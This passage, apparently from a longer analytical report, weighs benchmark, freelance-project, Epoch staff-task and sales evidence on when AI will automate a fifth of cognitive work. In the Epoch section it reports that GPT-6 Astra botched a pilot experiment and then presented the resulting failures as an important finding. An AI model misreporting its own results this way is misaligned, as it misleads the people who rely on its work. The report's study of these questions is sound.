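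Mertens and colleagues treat these projected dates as a fast scenario, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computation at the same rate. The far ends of the curve are the least certain, since the researchers had few observations near 99%. The graders scored only AI's responses, so the study doesn't show how often a manager would send back a colleague's work. People make mistakes too, so the right standard for many tasks may be lower than it seems.

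In the same data, new models beat old ones on tasks of every length, but large models beat small ones mainly on short tasks. Making models bigger without changing anything else would therefore have made AI's abilities more uneven.

### Whole projects

A paying client usually wants a finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test based on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the AI passes if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. In October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

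By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Press reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

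These projects are much larger than most tasks in the MIT study. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average was almost 29. But size does not seem to be why AI fails, since the Center for AI Safety found that AI succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or even slightly more often. AI could finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it could not transcribe a piece of music or test a video game by playing it. This is strong evidence that AI's abilities are uneven in a way the MIT study could not find, because its tasks had to fit into text.

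Many of the failures are visible only to someone who opens the files. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5 designed a much better engagement ring than earlier models had, but a professional would still have rejected the way the ring held the stone.

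AI was also poor at judging such work. The testers adjusted an automated judge until its verdicts on earlier models matched those of human evaluators, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. A firm therefore could not rely on AI to decide which of these projects to send to people.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Decoder reports that the 240 projects were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than hiring the freelancer. Many attempts cost less, so a client might still save money, but someone would also have to inspect every result. Clients can readily automate the 16% of projects that AI can do only if they know in advance which ones those are.

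The index is not a representative sample of cognitive work, because it includes a lot of design and multimedia, which require AI to operate graphical software, and very little of the routine writing that language models do best. The improvement from 2.5% to 15.8% came partly from better tools. In the July tests, a second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

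### A research group's own work

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the jobs of its own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, the testers listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average.

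However, Epoch would have rejected or revised the result of every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A result with a false conclusion is of little use, even if it meets most of the requirements.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model reached an employee's standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own work to better work by people.

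On the same test, then, AI met 82% of the requirements but finished none of the tasks. The 82% is too generous because easy requirements count as much as hard ones. The zero is too harsh because Epoch had already removed a task that AI could do, which was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If that task were included, AI would pass about one in twelve.

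Hong and colleagues think this explains why AI's economic effect has grown more slowly than its test scores. Someone still has to find and correct the mistakes in work that is 65% right. As models improve, they will meet all the requirements of one task after another, and staff will then hand those tasks over completely. If several tasks are stuck at 80% or 90% of the requirements, a modest improvement could complete many of them at once, which is another way gradual progress can lead to sudden automation.

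### What AI is used for

Davidson's yardstick offers a check on these tests. He valued 1% of cognitive tasks at about $500 billion a year, so

percentage of cognitive tasks = yearly AI sales ÷ $500 billion

Sales of $200 billion a year, for example, would correspond to 0.4%, and $500 billion to 1%. AI companies would have to sell $10 trillion a year to reach a fifth, which is far more than they sell now.

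This calculation uses what customers pay for AI, which can be far less than they would pay people for the same work. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a spending limit of a quarter of the average freelancer's fee. If AI always cost a quarter as much as a person, $200 billion of AI sales would replace $800 billion of human work, or 1.6% of cognitive tasks.

Short text tasks can cost even less. Suppose a 10-cent AI response replaces an hour and a half of work at $30 an hour, which would have cost $45, or 450 times as much. At that ratio, AI companies could replace $10 trillion of human work, a fifth of the total, with sales of only $22 billion. Low sales are therefore compatible with almost any level of AI ability.

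Sales can also make AI's share look too high. Much of the money pays for help that leaves a person in charge, for entertainment, or for work that nobody would have hired a person to do. A company that spends $1 million on programming assistants and keeps all its programmers adds to AI sales without automating a job.

Adoption surveys measure how many people use AI rather than how much work it does. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a month may count as a user, just like one who delegates half the day's work to it. If half of all workers used AI and it took over a tenth of each user's work, the adoption rate would be 50%, but AI would be doing 5% of the total work.

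Records of conversations with AI are more detailed. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have matched conversations to O*NET tasks, which shows what people use AI for. But a task can appear in these records even if only a small fraction of the people who do it for a living have tried AI. The records also miss tasks that AI could do but nobody has given it, which Davidson's measure would include. They are better evidence of which tasks AI will take over first than of what share it could take over.

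Firms also leave some of AI's ability unused because the best models are expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. In Davidson's terms, the model can't readily automate such a task, even if it does the task perfectly. A cheaper model may be good enough, though, and the price of any given level of ability has been falling.

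### Above or below a fifth

AI's scores on some tests of longer professional tasks are close to its scores on short ones. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, gives agents several-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best score of 75.5%, by Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 (see table).

| Measure | What it counts | Best result |
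|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Text responses that a manager would accept unchanged | just over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks in 2025 |
| Mercor | Score on tasks of several hours in three professions | 75.5% |
| Hong | Requirements met on Epoch's tasks | about 82% |
| Hong | Epoch's tasks done to an employee's standard | 0% |
| Center for AI Safety | Freelance projects that a client would accept | 15.8% |
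| Davidson's yardstick | AI sales relative to world pay | below 1% if sales are under $500 billion |

The measures above a fifth mostly count pieces of work that come with clear instructions and all the necessary material, while the measures below a fifth count finished products or money. Davidson's definition falls between the two. It counts small tasks, as the MIT study does, but only those that firms no longer need a person to do, which is closer to the Remote Labor Index's standard.

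AI benchmarks still cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 of them to the O*NET database and found that they cover 924 of its 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. In 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, at least one task had five or more test questions, but this was true of only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Researchers therefore know most about AI's abilities in fields such as computing, where it is probably strongest.

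OpenAI's GDPval is meant to be more representative. It compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 US occupations. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their own benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for comparing the newest models, but the one-fifth threshold applies to cognitive work as a whole. A test of it therefore has to include the fields where AI is of little use, weighted by what people earn there.

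Work done on a computer is also only part of cognitive work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI, asked whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concluded that it almost was, with important gaps, but added that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. A teacher calming a class and an electrician tracing a fault are doing cognitive work in Davidson's sense, but none of these tests measures it.

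Suppose half of all pay for cognitive work goes to tasks that AI could do on a computer. AI would then automate a fifth of cognitive work, measured by pay, once firms could hand over 40% of those tasks completely. If progress has continued at the rate in the MIT study, the best models now succeed at about 80% of text tasks that take an hour and a half. They still fail at one in five, which may keep firms from handing over even 40% of the tasks completely.

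AI has already reached a fifth if firms can tolerate that many failures, or catch them cheaply, in 40% of the computer tasks, but only 5% if they can do so in 10%. Routine customer questions, translation and simple programming with automatic tests could make up a good part of the 40%. The results from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index suggest that firms cannot yet do so in much other professional work. A share between a few per cent and a fifth fits the evidence best, though nobody has measured in what fraction of tasks firms can tolerate or cheaply catch the failures.

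### Compared with the expectations of 2023

Davidson's original best guesses put the automation of a fifth of cognitive tasks in the 2030s. He thought it would take about 10^32 operations of effective compute, while the language models of early 2023 had used about 10^24. That left a gap of eight orders of magnitude, ignoring improvements in algorithms between 2020 and 2023. Growth of one order of magnitude a year would close the gap by 2031, and half an order a year would close it by 2039.

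AI now seems likely to get there sooner. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months, and Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then. Even a much slower rise would take the score past 20% within a year. AI could then complete a fifth of a varied set of paid projects from beginning to end, though that would not be a fifth of all cognitive work. In the MIT projections, AI reaches 90% reliability on most text tasks between 2028 and 2030.

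If AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks earlier than expected, the estimate of the difficulty gap would also change. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since early 2023, it will reach about 10^28 operations in early 2027. Suppose AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks at that point. If full automation still needs 10^36 operations, as Davidson first thought, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, twice his best guess, and would take eight years to cross at the same growth rate. If it needs only 10^31, the lower figure he also considered, the gap is three orders of magnitude and would take three years. We cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth from evidence about the first fifth alone.
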